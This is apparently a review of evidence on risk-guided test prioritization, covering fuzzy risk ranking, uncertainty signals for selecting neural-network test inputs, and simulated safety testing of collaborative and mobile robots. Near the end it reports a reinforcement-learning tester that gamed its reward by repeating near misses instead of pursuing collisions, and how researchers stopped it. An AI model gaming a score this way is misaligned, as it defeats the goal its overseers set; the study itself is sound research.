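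Hettiarachchi, Do and Choi (2015), in *Risk-based Test Case Prioritization Using a Fuzzy Expert System*, went further by checking whether the faults found early were in risky parts of the program. They rated each requirement by its complexity, its size, how much it had changed and the security threats it faced. To make the last two ratings less subjective, they used a *fuzzy expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules to graded judgements. One rule gives a requirement a high modification score if it has changed moderately and is very likely to change again. A value can count as partly "medium" and partly "high", so there is no sharp boundary between them.

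They tried the method on three versions of iTrust, an open-source electronic health records system, each with 122 to 157 tests, and on Capstone, an online examination system with 42 tests. Capstone counts as the industrial example, although graduate students built it with a local company. The faults were *mutations*, small deliberate changes to the code.

The table compares five ways of ordering the tests for the first version of iTrust. The last two columns show the share of the total severity weight that the tests had found after 25% and 50% of them had run.

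| Order of tests | APFD (%) | Severity weight found after 25% of tests | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 44 | 0% | 26% |
| Most code statements first | 53 | 26% | 71% |
| Groups of similar requirements | 75 | 7% | 31% |
| The researchers' earlier risk method | 60 | 30% | 68% |
| Fuzzy risk method | 63 | 26% | 71% |

Grouping similar requirements gave the best APFD by a wide margin, but it was among the worst methods at finding severe faults early. The fuzzy risk method did far better on severity, but running the tests that execute the most code first produced almost identical figures without requiring risk estimates. The fuzzy risk method had a clearer advantage in the third version, whose code had changed a great deal. After a quarter of the tests, it had found 71% of the severity weight, compared with 47% for the order based on code statements and 19% for the earlier risk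 method.

Two features of the study make these results look better than they are. Hettiarachchi and colleagues calculated the severity of each planted fault partly from the same requirement risks they used to order the tests. If those risk estimates were wrong, the severity weights would share the error, and the method could still score well. The estimates also came from a single graduate student, who had several years of experience in the software industry.

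The study also uses a weak baseline. It reports an improvement of 176% over the original order in the third version of iTrust, from an APFD of 29% to 79%. But a random order would average at least 50%, provided every fault has a test that exposes it. The original order was therefore worse than an average random order, and the improvement over random could be no more than about 59%. The study did not include a fully random order.

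Lachmann, Beddig and colleagues, in *Risk-Based Integration Testing of Software Product Lines*, did include one. They tested software that controls comfort functions in a car, such as powered windows, finger protection and a remote key. Customers can combine the features in 11,616 ways, and the researchers tested 17 variants one after another, starting from a core version. Each of the 27 features was rated by hand for impact, from 1 to 5. A program then estimated each component's likelihood of failure from how much its connections differed from those in the variants already tested.

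The researchers planted an average of 1.5 faults in each variant and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the first experiment, they placed faults in any component that had changed. In the second, they placed them only in changed components of features with an impact of at least 3. The figures are median APFDs.

| Order of tests | Faults in any changed component | Faults in important changed components |
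|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Most changed first | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk first | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Change and risk combined | between 0.75 and 0.86 | 0.87 |

When every fault counted equally, ordering tests by risk was barely better than random and much worse than ordering by change alone. Ordering by risk also considers impact, so some early tests go to important components that have changed little. When only important faults counted, ordering by risk did better than ordering by change, but only by 0.02.

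The faults were also where the ranking would lead a tester to look. Lachmann and colleagues made a fault more likely the more a component had changed, and their likelihood estimate also rises with change. In the second experiment, they chose the important components using the same impact ratings that ordered the tests. The results therefore show how much a tester can gain from a ranking that is broadly right, but not how often a ranking is right, which the gain depends on according to the theory.

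### Trials with real faults

Using real bugs avoids this circularity. In *Test Case Analytics*, Noor and Hemmati used bugs from the recent history of two widely used Java libraries, Commons Lang and Joda Time. They rated a test as riskier if it called many of the same pieces of code as earlier failing tests. This method can rank new tests, whereas simply prioritizing tests that have failed before cannot.

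The study ranked the tests for ten versions of each library. The older method could rank only one of the 30 tests that failed, because most of the others were new, so it was easy to beat. However, it ranked that one test first out of 44, while the new method ranked it 15th.

Noor and Hemmati's new method ranked 28 of the failing tests and placed 22 of them in the top half of their lists, whereas a random order would put about 14 there. This is encouraging, but the 22 are not independent, since nine come from just two versions. Some rankings were also poor. In one version of Joda Time, the two failing tests came 66th and 67th out of 81. Noor and Hemmati also ranked tests only within groups that they already knew contained a failing test, which a tester would not know in advance.

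Companies have reported using the method on their own products, usually without a comparison. *Risk-based testing reduces time to market of dynamic EDA tools* (Bahnasawi, Khater and ElAdawi) describes its use at Siemens on two programs for designing computer chips. Both programs place components at random, so they have far more possible outputs than anyone can check. The testers scored each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two scores.

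For the first program, testing the critical risks exposed five bugs, all of which interrupted work that the customer had described. For the second, the team found a contradiction between two documents but no further bugs. The Siemens engineers acknowledge that ordinary testing would also have caught the contradiction early. Identifying and scoring the risks took about 90 minutes (roughly 4%) of the five-day schedule for the first program and 80 minutes (roughly 6%) of the three-day schedule for the second.

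That is little effort, but the report cannot show whether it helped the company find more bugs. No second team tested the same programs without the ranking, so five days of random or routine testing might have found the same five bugs. The testers also rated 15 of 36 risks as critical for the first program and 13 of 28 for the second. With nearly half of the risks in the top class, the ranking gave little guidance about which of those critical risks to test first.

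### Evidence from insurance companies

A larger industrial study, *Prioritizing Test Gaps by Risk in Industrial Practice* (Haas, Sailer and colleagues, 2025), ranked *test gaps* by risk in eight business systems at the German insurers Munich Re and LV 1871. A test gap is code that no test has run since it was last changed. In an earlier industrial study that the paper cites, about half of all changes went into use untested, and these changes contained up to five times as many defects as the rest of the system.

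Their program scores each gap on twelve measures, including how many lines changed, how much more complex the code became, and how central it is to the rest of the system. Code that many other parts depend on scores higher because a defect there could do more damage. The researchers chose simple measures partly because more elaborate models that predict defects in individual functions had not done significantly better than random guessing under realistic conditions.

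Haas and colleagues compared the scores with 31 past reviews, in which quality engineers had marked 181 of 2,039 gaps as risky. Half of the risky gaps were in the first 35% of their ranked lists, compared with the first 50% expected in random order. Doubling the two most influential weights improved the figure from 35% to 30%. But they found and measured this improvement on the same reviews, so 35% is the safer estimate.

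The figure is modest partly because the reviewers marked so many gaps as risky. For one system they marked 59 of 77, and no ranking can put that many near the top of the list. The study also uses a measure that corrects for this, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The median review scored 0.27, and three of the 31 reviews were no better than chance.

The study measured agreement with experts, not how many of the gaps contained faults. The number of changed lines was most closely related to the experts' judgement, so the experts and the program may both overrate the danger of long changes. The experts could also be wrong where the program was right. In two of eight interviews, they changed their ranking after learning how central a piece of code was, which they had not known when they wrote the reviews. The reviewers and some of the researchers worked for the same company, although none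 of the researchers were interviewed.

Haas's doctoral dissertation, *Test Suite Optimization for Human-in-the-loop Testing Processes in Industry* (2025), also measured failures. It studied manual tests, which took up to five person-months per round at the partner companies. Selecting and ordering these tests with techniques developed for automated testing caught up to 81% of the failures and cut testing time by 43%.

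Randomly dropping enough tests to save 43% of the time would keep about 57% of the failing tests on average, so the selection was better than random dropping, at least in the best case. Whether a company should use the selection depends on how much harm the missed failures could do.

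## Can a model's own outputs show which tests to run first?

Experts' ratings and records of code changes can rank the parts of a program, but they help little in choosing between two photographs of the same bench. The camera above the robot arm takes about 108,000 images an hour. Somebody has to mark the hands in an image before testers can tell whether the hand detector was right about it. At ten seconds an image, labeling one hour of video would take 300 hours.

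If the team can afford to label only 1,000 images, it wants the ones the detector most probably got wrong. Some of the numbers the detector computes while processing an image help to predict errors, and they are available before anyone labels the image. The team can also use them to choose which scenes to run in an expensive simulator.

### Signals that may predict an error

A network that sorts images into classes usually gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Suppose a network labels whatever is in front of the arm as a hand, a tool or an empty bench. *DeepGini* (2019) proposed ranking inputs by

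DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the score for class *i*. If the scores were true probabilities, this would be the chance that two labels drawn at random from them differ. Testers start with the highest values. A simpler signal is the *margin*, the gap between the two highest scores, where testers start with the smallest.

| Scores for hand, tool and empty bench | DeepGini | Margin |
|---|---|---|
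| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

DeepGini prioritizes the second image because its scores are more spread out, while the margin prioritizes the first because two of its classes are tied. With only two classes, ranking by DeepGini, by the margin or by the highest score alone always gives the same order.

*Ensemble disagreement* is the share of networks, trained separately on the same task, that do not give the most common answer. If seven out of ten answer "hand", the disagreement is 0.3. *Monte Carlo dropout*, a version that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off.

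*Surprise adequacy* measures how far an input is from the training data. It uses the network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units (neurons) produce for each image. The distance-based version is

surprise = a / b

where *a* is the distance from the new image's activations to those of the nearest training image in the predicted class, and *b* is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. If *b* is 4, an image at distance 1 scores 0.25 and one at distance 6 scores 1.5. Testers usually start with the highest scores.

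*Neuron coverage* adapts code coverage to neural networks. A neuron counts as covered when its activation passes a threshold. Testers start with the inputs that cover the most neurons, or the most neurons not covered by earlier tests. Coverage is only weakly linked to errors, since an image can activate many neurons and still get the right label.

### Which signals find errors soonest?

An early large comparison favoured the simplest signals. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 32,200 models and measured how early each test order exposed the models' errors. The table gives the APFD in per cent on ordinary test data, with each wrong answer counted as a separate fault. A random order scores about 50.

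| Data | DeepGini | Highest score alone | Surprise adequacy | Neuron coverage (one version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98 | 98 | 92 | 39 |
| Clothing | 86 | 86 | 77 | 41 |
| Small colour photographs | 71 | 71 | 61 | 49 |
| Film reviews | 74 | 74 | 66 | 27 |

DeepGini also took about a second to rank the digits, while surprise adequacy took almost 18 minutes.

Newer methods have not clearly outperformed these signals. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on six image and text datasets, each in ordinary, corrupted and deliberately manipulated form. The margin had an average rank of 5.8 and DeepGini 6.3, while recent specialised methods ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) had reported that its method, one of these, gave significantly better results than all the methods it was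 compared with, but that method's average rank in the 2026 comparison was 9.2.

Li and colleagues' own method came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. It considers both how close an input is to a rival class and how few training examples of the predicted class lie near it. Its APFD was on average about 6% higher than DeepGini's, a modest gain. Its inventors ran the comparison, so the result needs the same independent check that the 2022 method failed.

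The signals are less reliable when inputs differ from the training data. On the clothing images, DeepGini's APFD fell from 84% to 55% after corruption, and the best method reached only 59%. Part of this fall may come from APFD itself, because even a perfect order scores only 1 − *e*/2 when a share *e* of the answers are wrong. The maximum is 96% for the ordinary clothing images, where the model was wrong 7.5% of the time, but would be 60% for a model that was wrong 80% of the time.

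Results from images also carry over only partly to other tasks. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated earlier experiments, this time on 17 models that classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Uncertainty again helped find failures early, but results varied widely between tasks and models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about surprise adequacy in a large study, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They selected between 50 and 200 inputs at a time from collections of digits, film reviews and Android apps. In an average selection of 125 inputs, surprise adequacy found 105 errors, DeepGini 59 and random selection about 16. The methods' ranking changed little under five kinds of data shift.

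Surprise adequacy did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison, but they spread the tests over different levels of surprise instead of starting with the most surprising inputs. When Weiss and Tonella spread their tests this way, surprise adequacy's score on digits fell from 92% to about 65%. This difference in ordering does not explain why surprise adequacy beat DeepGini in one study and lost to it in others. A team can find out which signal works better for its own detector by comparing both on a few hundred images it has already labelled.

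Zhang and colleagues also counted kinds of error by grouping similar errors and treating each group as one fault. Retraining a model on part of a group improved its accuracy on the rest of that group far more than on other groups, which supports this approach. On ordinary film reviews, surprise adequacy found about 120 errors per selection and random selection about 20, but surprise adequacy's errors fell into an average of 2.2 groups and random selection's into 3.4. Across all the classification tasks, however, surprise adequacy found the most groups.

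Tests chosen because the model is likely to fail them also give a badly biased estimate of its accuracy. In the same study, estimates from the most surprising inputs were off by 73 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for estimates from randomly selected inputs. A team that wants to know the error rate needs a separate random sample.

### Object detectors and steering

An object detector draws a box around each object and scores the box. If it misses a hand completely, there is no box and no score, so DeepGini has nothing to rank. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) therefore trained a second, smaller network to predict from the detector's activations whether the detector had missed anything in an image.

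Keser and Knoll tried this with two detectors on two collections of driving images, and measured how often an image with a missed object scored higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. On KITTI, which has about 7,500 images, the detectors' own confidence scores achieved 0.85 and 0.74, and the second network achieved 0.91 and 0.84. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the second network improved on the confidence scores by less than 0.02. Keser and Knoll designed the network to raise an alarm during driving and did not test it for sorting stored images. A team could use its predictions that way, but would need labelled images to train it.

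Some false alarms were mistakes in the labels. In one image, the detector correctly found distant vehicles that the human labellers left out. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the objects. When a highly ranked image seems to show an error, testers should check the label before attributing the error to the detector.

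DeepGini and the margin do not work for a network that outputs a steering angle, because the network has no classes to score. Neuron coverage did best on this task in Zhang and colleagues' study, finding 66 errors on average, compared with 38 for random selection. On one of the four steering models, however, it found 29 errors and random selection found 35. These counts are averages over eleven definitions of an error, ranging from any deviation to one of more than 25 degrees, so they include many deviations too small to matter.

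### Likely errors and harmful errors

All these signals estimate likelihood and ignore severity. The comparisons count every error equally, so a method gets as much credit for finding a mislabelled shirt as it would for finding a missed pedestrian. A team can add severity with a table of costs. If C(ŷ, j) is the harm done when the model answers ŷ and the truth is *j*, then

expected cost = Σ pⱼ · C(ŷ, j)

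Suppose that confusing two distant road signs costs 1, and missing a pedestrian costs 100.

| Image | Scores | DeepGini | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant sign | 0.5 for one sign, 0.5 for another | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Shape at the roadside | 0.96 empty road, 0.04 pedestrian | 0.08 | 4 |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes | 0.999 empty road, 0.001 pedestrian | 0.002 | 0.1 |

DeepGini puts the sign first, although an error there would do little harm. Ranking by expected harm puts the shape at the roadside first, which is a better use of a tester's time. But the pedestrian in dark clothes is still last, because the model gives almost no probability to a pedestrian being there.

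Assigning a fixed severity to errors in each class is also crude, since missing a pedestrian 80 metres away is less dangerous than missing one 8 metres away. The pedestrians' positions are unknown before labelling, but the vehicle's speed and distance-sensor readings are usually stored with the image. The team can use them to estimate the speed of a possible impact and take the severity from an injury-risk curve. At the bench, the team could give more weight to images recorded while the arm was moving fast.

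Alternatively, testers can ignore the detector's confidence scores and multiply the miss rate in each situation, as Herd and colleagues estimate it, by the severity of a miss there. If earlier tests showed that the detector often misses people in fog, every foggy image taken at high speed moves up the list, however confident the detector was. This method requires labelled results from earlier tests in fog.

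The arm hardly reacts to one missed image, so the team should rank short sequences instead of single images and give the most weight to sequences where a miss would probably last.

### Why confident errors escape

The network's scores must add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, even when an image resembles nothing in its training data. An image of a grey glove on a grey bench may therefore score 0.99 for "empty bench". Any ranking that starts with the least certain images will place this one near the end, and the team will run out of budget long before reaching it.

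In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared methods on five collections of images, including traffic signs, using each method to select a tenth of the images for labelling. On ordinary test data, DeepGini found 69% of the errors it could have found in that many images, compared with 61% for surprise adequacy and 14% for random selection.

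The researchers then altered the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of some images until the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, usually above 95%, and mixed these images into the test data. DeepGini found none of these confident errors, Monte Carlo dropout found 1%, and surprise adequacy and random selection each found 9%. The best method averaged 14%, mostly because it found 87% for a single model. When Hu and colleagues added images that the model classified correctly but with low confidence, DeepGini's result on the whole set fell from 69% to 14%, about the same as random selection.

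The experiment shows that a team cannot treat a lack of failures among images the model is uncertain about as evidence that its confident predictions are right. It does not show how common confident errors are in normal use, because the images were constructed deliberately.

*Calibration* adjusts the scores to match how often the model is right, but it doesn't necessarily change which images come first. With two classes, a correction that lowers 0.99 to 0.90 lowers 0.95 to below 0.90, so the order stays the same. Li and colleagues included two methods meant to correct unreliable confidence, which had average ranks of 6.3 and 8.3, no better than DeepGini's 6.3.

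Calibration is more useful when the team also weighs severity. If calibration raises the pedestrian's score in the last row of the table from 0.001 to 0.02, the expected harm rises from 0.1 to 2 and the image moves ahead of the distant sign on the list. Calibrating each situation separately can also help. If predictions scored 0.99 are right 99% of the time with bare hands but only 80% with grey gloves, the gloved images should move up the list.

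Comparing a model's outputs with those of an independent source can reveal confident errors. If the detector reports an empty bench and a depth sensor registers something 30 centimetres from the arm, someone should label that image, even if the detector's confidence is high. The second source has to fail in different situations from the first. The poor result for Monte Carlo dropout suggests that variations of one network make the same errors, and two separate networks may do so as well if neither was trained on images of grey gloves.

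The team should also label some images at random. Suppose it can label 1,000 images out of 10,000, and the detector confidently misses a grey glove in 100 of them. If the team labels only the 1,000 most uncertain images, it might find none of the missed gloves. If it labels the 750 most uncertain images and 250 chosen at random from the rest, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one, and can then search for more. If there are only five such images, the chance falls to about 13%.

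## What has risk-guided testing found in collaborative robots?

When a hand detector misses a hand, whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the robot arm and the worker do next. To study this, researchers place a simulated worker beside a simulated robot and use *search-based testing*, in which an optimisation algorithm looks for tests that push a risk metric towards failure. In most comparisons, these searches found more dangerous situations than random testing with the same number of runs. Random testing did as well or better when few runs were allowed or when dangerous situations were common. All of these trials ran in simulation, and many used robots with safety flaws that the researchers had planted.

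### Why is the worker hard to test?

An industrial robot usually repeats a fixed program, but a worker may skip a step, walk faster than usual or put a part down in an odd place. Safety standards require engineers to consider such mistakes as well as the normal routine. Engineers can't ask real workers to make every possible mistake beside a moving arm, and there are too many to simulate.

In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) give an example of how quickly the number of possible worker action sequences grows. A worker brings parts to a fixed robot arm, which machines each one and loads it onto a mobile robot that carries it away. The worker has four possible actions: walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down, or wait. A normal cycle takes six actions: walk, pick up, wait for the mobile robot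 to pass, walk back, put down, and wait again. If any action could come at any point, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences.

The worker can also carry out each sequence in different ways. Huck and colleagues varied the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. With only five values for each, there are 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 behaviours to simulate.

### Narrowing the search

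The method first discards sequences that cannot happen, such as putting down a part before picking one up. It does this with a *finite state machine*, a diagram of where the worker and the part can be and which actions are possible in each case. Only 266 of the 4,096 sequences remain, but testing them with five values for each setting would still take 33,250 simulations.

Next, it orders the 266 sequences by *error distance*, the smallest number of basic mistakes that would turn the normal routine into each sequence. A basic mistake is adding, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, a worker who waits before putting the part down, instead of afterwards, has made one mistake. Error distance serves as a rough substitute for likelihood, on the assumption that people rarely make many mistakes in a single cycle.

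The search then has two stages. In the exploration stage, it simulates the sequences in order, with normal speed and placement, and records how dangerous each one was. In the exploitation stage, it returns to the most dangerous sequences that have not yet crossed the safety limit and adjusts the speed and placement to make them more dangerous. It tries about eight settings for a sequence before moving to the next.

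### The risk metric

At each moment of a simulation, the method gives the situation a score.

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Robot slower than a critical speed, typically 250 millimetres per second | 0 |
| Robot at or above that speed, no contact | e^(−d), where *d* is the distance to the worker |
| Robot at or above that speed, contact | F/F_max + 1, where *F* is the contact force and F_max the limit for that part of the body |

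A fast-moving arm scores about 0.61 when it is half a metre from the worker and 0.90 at ten centimetres. If it hits the worker with 70% of the permitted force, it scores 1.7. A run's score is the highest value reached at any moment, and Huck and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if its score exceeded 1.7.

The extra 1 ensures that every fast collision scores higher than every near miss. Most runs end without a collision, so scoring near misses also helps guide the search.

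The metric's score of zero for slow robots is harder to justify. By the simplified calculation used earlier for a trapped hand, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at 240 millimetres per second could produce a peak force of about 208 newtons. The metric would score this as harmless, although it is well above the 140 newtons that Robotiq gives for finger contact. A team worried about trapped hands would need to score contact force at low speeds too.

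### What did the search find?

Huck and colleagues planted safety flaws in the simulated workplace so that both the arm and the mobile robot could injure a worker who departed from the routine. They compared three methods. *Strict priority* tests the sequences in order of their risk scores. *Probabilistic priority* picks sequences at random, favoring those with higher scores. *Random search* picks both sequences and settings at random and ignores error distance and risk. The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences found over ten test runs of each method.

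| Method | With 500 simulations | With 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 34.0 | 16.9 |
| Random search | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| Probabilistic priority | 23.7 | 11.9 |

With 500 simulations, strict priority was better than random search. Its worst run found 30 hazardous sequences, while the best random run found 29. With 300 simulations, the averages were almost the same, but random search was less consistent. Its runs found between 9 and 24 hazardous sequences, compared with 14 to 19 for strict priority.

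How the method divided its budget probably explains much of this difference. It set aside 60% of the simulations for exploration. With a budget of 500, it could try all 266 sequences and still had 234 simulations left for making the dangerous ones worse. With 300, it tried only the 180 sequences closest to the normal routine and never reached the other 86. Random search also tries about 180 different sequences in 300 draws, but it picks them from the whole list.

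With 300 simulations, strict priority found hazardous sequences that were an average of 2.6 mistakes away from the routine, compared with 3.0 for random search. If workers seldom make several mistakes in one cycle, the sequences strict priority found are somewhat more relevant, even though it found no more of them than random search did. Probabilistic priority did worst at both budgets because it wasted simulations on low-risk sequences.

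Huck and colleagues also varied the share of a total of 266 simulations used for exploration. Shares of 40% and 60% gave the best results. With less exploration, the search missed promising sequences, and with more, it had too few simulations left to exploit them. They caution that the best share could be quite different in another workplace.

These are counts of hazardous sequences, several of which may expose the same flaw.

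### Six robot cells with one flaw each

In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the same three researchers examined how often a search misses a flaw completely. They built six simulated robot cells and planted one flaw in each, such as a fence with an opening that the worker could reach through. At each of eight steps, the simulated worker could combine one of six walking movements with one of six upper-body movements. These 36 combinations per step allowed about 2.8 trillion possible sequences, and each test run could try only 320.

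The guided method was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which treats the worker's choices as branches of a tree. It returns more often to branches that have led to danger, but also keeps trying branches it has rarely visited. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems*, the approach is based on adaptive stress testing, which engineers had already used in aerospace and automated driving.

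Tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 test runs, and random search missed it in seven. If the two methods were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this difference alone is not conclusive. But tree search was also faster in all six cells, needing an average of 13 to 132 sequences to find the flaw, compared with 29 to 203 for random search.

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a doctoral thesis, examines the one flaw that tree search missed. A pressure-sensitive mat in front of a fenced cell stopped the robot when someone stepped on it, but a worker could walk around either side of the mat. On the left, the worker could reach a fast-moving part of the arm, while on the right they could reach only the slower part near its base, where a collision stayed below the force limit. The search kept returning to the collision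 on the right, which scored fairly high, and never found the more dangerous one on the left.

This is a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the score although a much higher score exists elsewhere. A simple precaution is to restart the search from several points. The team could also start some searches on each side of the cell, since it already knows the layout.

### When dangerous behaviour is easy to find

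The thesis includes three more realistic workplaces, in which the worker has to follow a sensible order of actions. In one, the worker brings parts to a robot that drills them. A laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes near, but the stop is slow and the worker can switch the scanner off. The other two are versions of a gearbox assembly station at a German car plant, where a robot lowers a gearwheel into a housing while the worker fits other parts. One version has no safeguard, and the second has a *light curtain*, a set of beams that stops the robot when something crosses them, but the stop comes too late.

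With 500 simulations per method, tree search found more dangerous sequences than random search at the drilling station and at the gearbox station with the light curtain, but fewer at the gearbox station without a safeguard.

Huck suspected that random search had done better there because dangerous sequences were so common. Tree search tends to settle on a few dangerous sequences and repeat them with different walking speeds or hand positions. This is a good use of simulations when such sequences are rare, but when they are common, random search finds more of them by trying a wider variety.

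To check this, Huck varied how quickly the robot stopped after someone crossed the light curtain and kept everything else about the workplace the same. When the robot reacted slowly or not at all, random search found more dangerous sequences than tree search. As the robot reacted faster and collisions became rarer, tree search overtook random search and its lead grew.

The result suggests that a team can start with random tests, which take little effort, and fix the obvious flaws before moving to guided search. Guided search becomes more valuable once random tests seldom reveal flaws, which is also when passing them is most likely to give false confidence.

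### A trial in which guided search made no difference

Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, found almost no difference between guided and random search. Their simulation was based on a real factory cell in which a robot arm takes small metal assemblies from a worker and carries them to a spot welder. They replaced the real cell's protective cage with a sensor that stops the arm when the worker enters.

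They first carried out an STPA, which works back from losses to unsafe commands. The analysis gave them three hazards to monitor, such as the arm moving too fast near a person, and two *unsafe control actions*, such as moving the arm while something is in its way. A run scored up to ten points for each hazard and one for each unsafe control action, so the most dangerous run possible would score 32.

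The study compared six search methods, with 1,000 runs each. One was random. Two were *genetic algorithms*, which repeatedly keep the best tests and alter them slightly. One looked for dangerous runs and the other for safe ones. The remaining three were versions of *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best example of each kind of situation instead of a single best example overall.

All six methods triggered every monitored hazard and unsafe control action. Lesage and Alexander also measured how many combinations of two conditions, such as "worker in the cell" and "arm moving", each method covered. Random search covered 54.8%, and the others covered between 54.1% and 55.0%. Full coverage was impossible because some combinations cannot occur, such as the worker being at the bench and at the welder at the same time.

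Lesage and Alexander blame the setup, which produced hazards so readily that any method could find them. Their figures support this: only one of the six methods ever found a configuration in which nothing went wrong. The trial is therefore weak evidence against guided search in a well-protected cell. Still, a team could have built an elaborate search for this setup and gained nothing over random testing. The coverage measure also made similar results more likely, because random tests naturally spread across many combinations and coverage doesn't reflect how soon a method finds a dangerous one.

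### Hazards outside the model

The same 6,000 runs exposed gaps in the safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to precede every hazard, so that a search could use those actions as early warnings. But some hazards occurred without one under all six methods.

Some of these involved the arm's speed. None of the monitored unsafe control actions concerned speed, so the arm could move too fast without any earlier warning. The full STPA included some that did, but they applied to particular tasks, such as handing over a part, that the simulation left out. Even the full list would not have covered every case.

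Other collisions involved a worker hitting an arm that was standing still. The analysis had treated the arm's movements, but not the worker's, as commands that could be unsafe, because nothing in its model controlled the worker. The simulation counted any touch as a collision regardless of speed, so some of these collisions would be harmless in practice, and Huck and colleagues' metric would score them zero.

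Testers should search for hazards directly as well as for their predicted causes. When Lesage and Alexander reviewed examples of different kinds of run, they also found that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone, or hit a worker at the bench without leaving the cell.

A method that relies more heavily on a model of the workplace has the same weakness. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified model to list potentially dangerous sequences of actions before running any simulations. The model records which actions are possible and whether the worker and the moving robot can be in the same area, but leaves out exact distances and times. It is simple enough for a computer to check every sequence up to a chosen length. A detailed simulation then tests only the sequences on the list.

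In one suspicious sequence at the drilling station, the worker started the robot in a mode that ignores the laser scanner, then fetched a part and placed it in front of the robot while the drill was still running. The danger comes from the order of these actions, each of which is possible by itself.

Huck's thesis gives the results for the three workplaces. The model reduced 17,441 possible sequences at the drilling station to 22, and the simulation confirmed at least 21 of them as dangerous. At the gearbox station, it reduced 366 sequences to 83. The simulation confirmed 45 of these as dangerous without the light curtain and 13 with it. The combined method found more dangerous sequences than either random search or tree search in all three workplaces.

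The model's list also left out some dangerous sequences. At the gearbox station without the light curtain, the methods that relied on simulation alone found eleven of these. In one, the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The model could not represent this accident because it treated pressing the button as a deliberate action. The simulation included the worker's body shape and the button's position, so the accident could occur there without anyone having predicted it.

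Huck suggests starting the simulation with the suspicious sequences but letting it depart from them. A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for sequences that the model classifies as safe.

### Mobile robots and a tester that gamed its score

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras track people on the factory floor, and the robot's controller predicts where they will walk and plans a path around them. As a backup, laser scanners on the robot can trigger an emergency stop.

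They controlled the simulated worker with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. At each step, the program chose how fast the worker walked and how sharply the worker turned. A collision with the moving robot earned between 100 and 200 points, depending on both their speeds. Each step in which the robot moved without touching the worker earned up to one point, with more points the closer they were. The researchers did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into it from behind, because those would not be the robot's fault.

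The program learned to exploit a real weakness in the design. The scanners covered the areas in front of and behind the robot but left a gap between them. The worker would wait for the front of the robot to pass and then step into the gap.

It also learned a behavior the researchers did not want. The worker walked in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, stepped away so that it restarted, and repeated this until time ran out. A collision would have ended the run, whereas a long series of near misses kept earning points. This is *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In some cases, this behavior brought the simulations to a standstill.

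The researchers then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each run instead of adding up the points. Repeating near misses no longer brought any benefit, and the researchers saw no more reward hacking. The simulations also took 19% to 61% less time. This version found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the version that added up the points did so in 19.

Purely random workers kept walking into walls, so the researchers prevented them from choosing steps that led into one. This made random testing a stronger baseline and the comparisons fairer.

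Other trials with mobile robots have varied the obstacles instead of a person's movements. *A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* describes AmbieGen, a tool that uses genetic algorithms to generate tests for systems including a robot that avoids obstacles. AmbieGen's guided versions outperformed random search.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (October 2025) reported a trial with ANYmal, an industrial four-legged inspection robot. Researchers and engineers from its manufacturer, ANYbotics, adapted Surrealist, a tool originally made for testing drones, to search for obstacle arrangements that the robot would struggle to get past. In a pilot phase, the generated tests exposed serious weaknesses in one experimental navigation algorithm, which succeeded only 40.3% of the time.

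The search deliberately produced difficult arrangements, so the 60% failure rate doesn't predict how often the algorithm would fail on ordinary inspection rounds. It is more useful for comparing algorithms on the same tests or deciding which one needs more work before it is tried on a real robot.

### More failures or more kinds of failure?

Risk-guided testing found more collisions than random testing, but only slightly more types of collision. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues sorted the mobile robot's collisions into nine types, or eight when the robot had no scanner, using features such as direction, speed and whether a scanner had already triggered. Counting the types separately for each of the nine test setups, there were 78 to find. The version that rewarded only the most dangerous moment found 62, the version that added up the points found 61, and random testing found 59.

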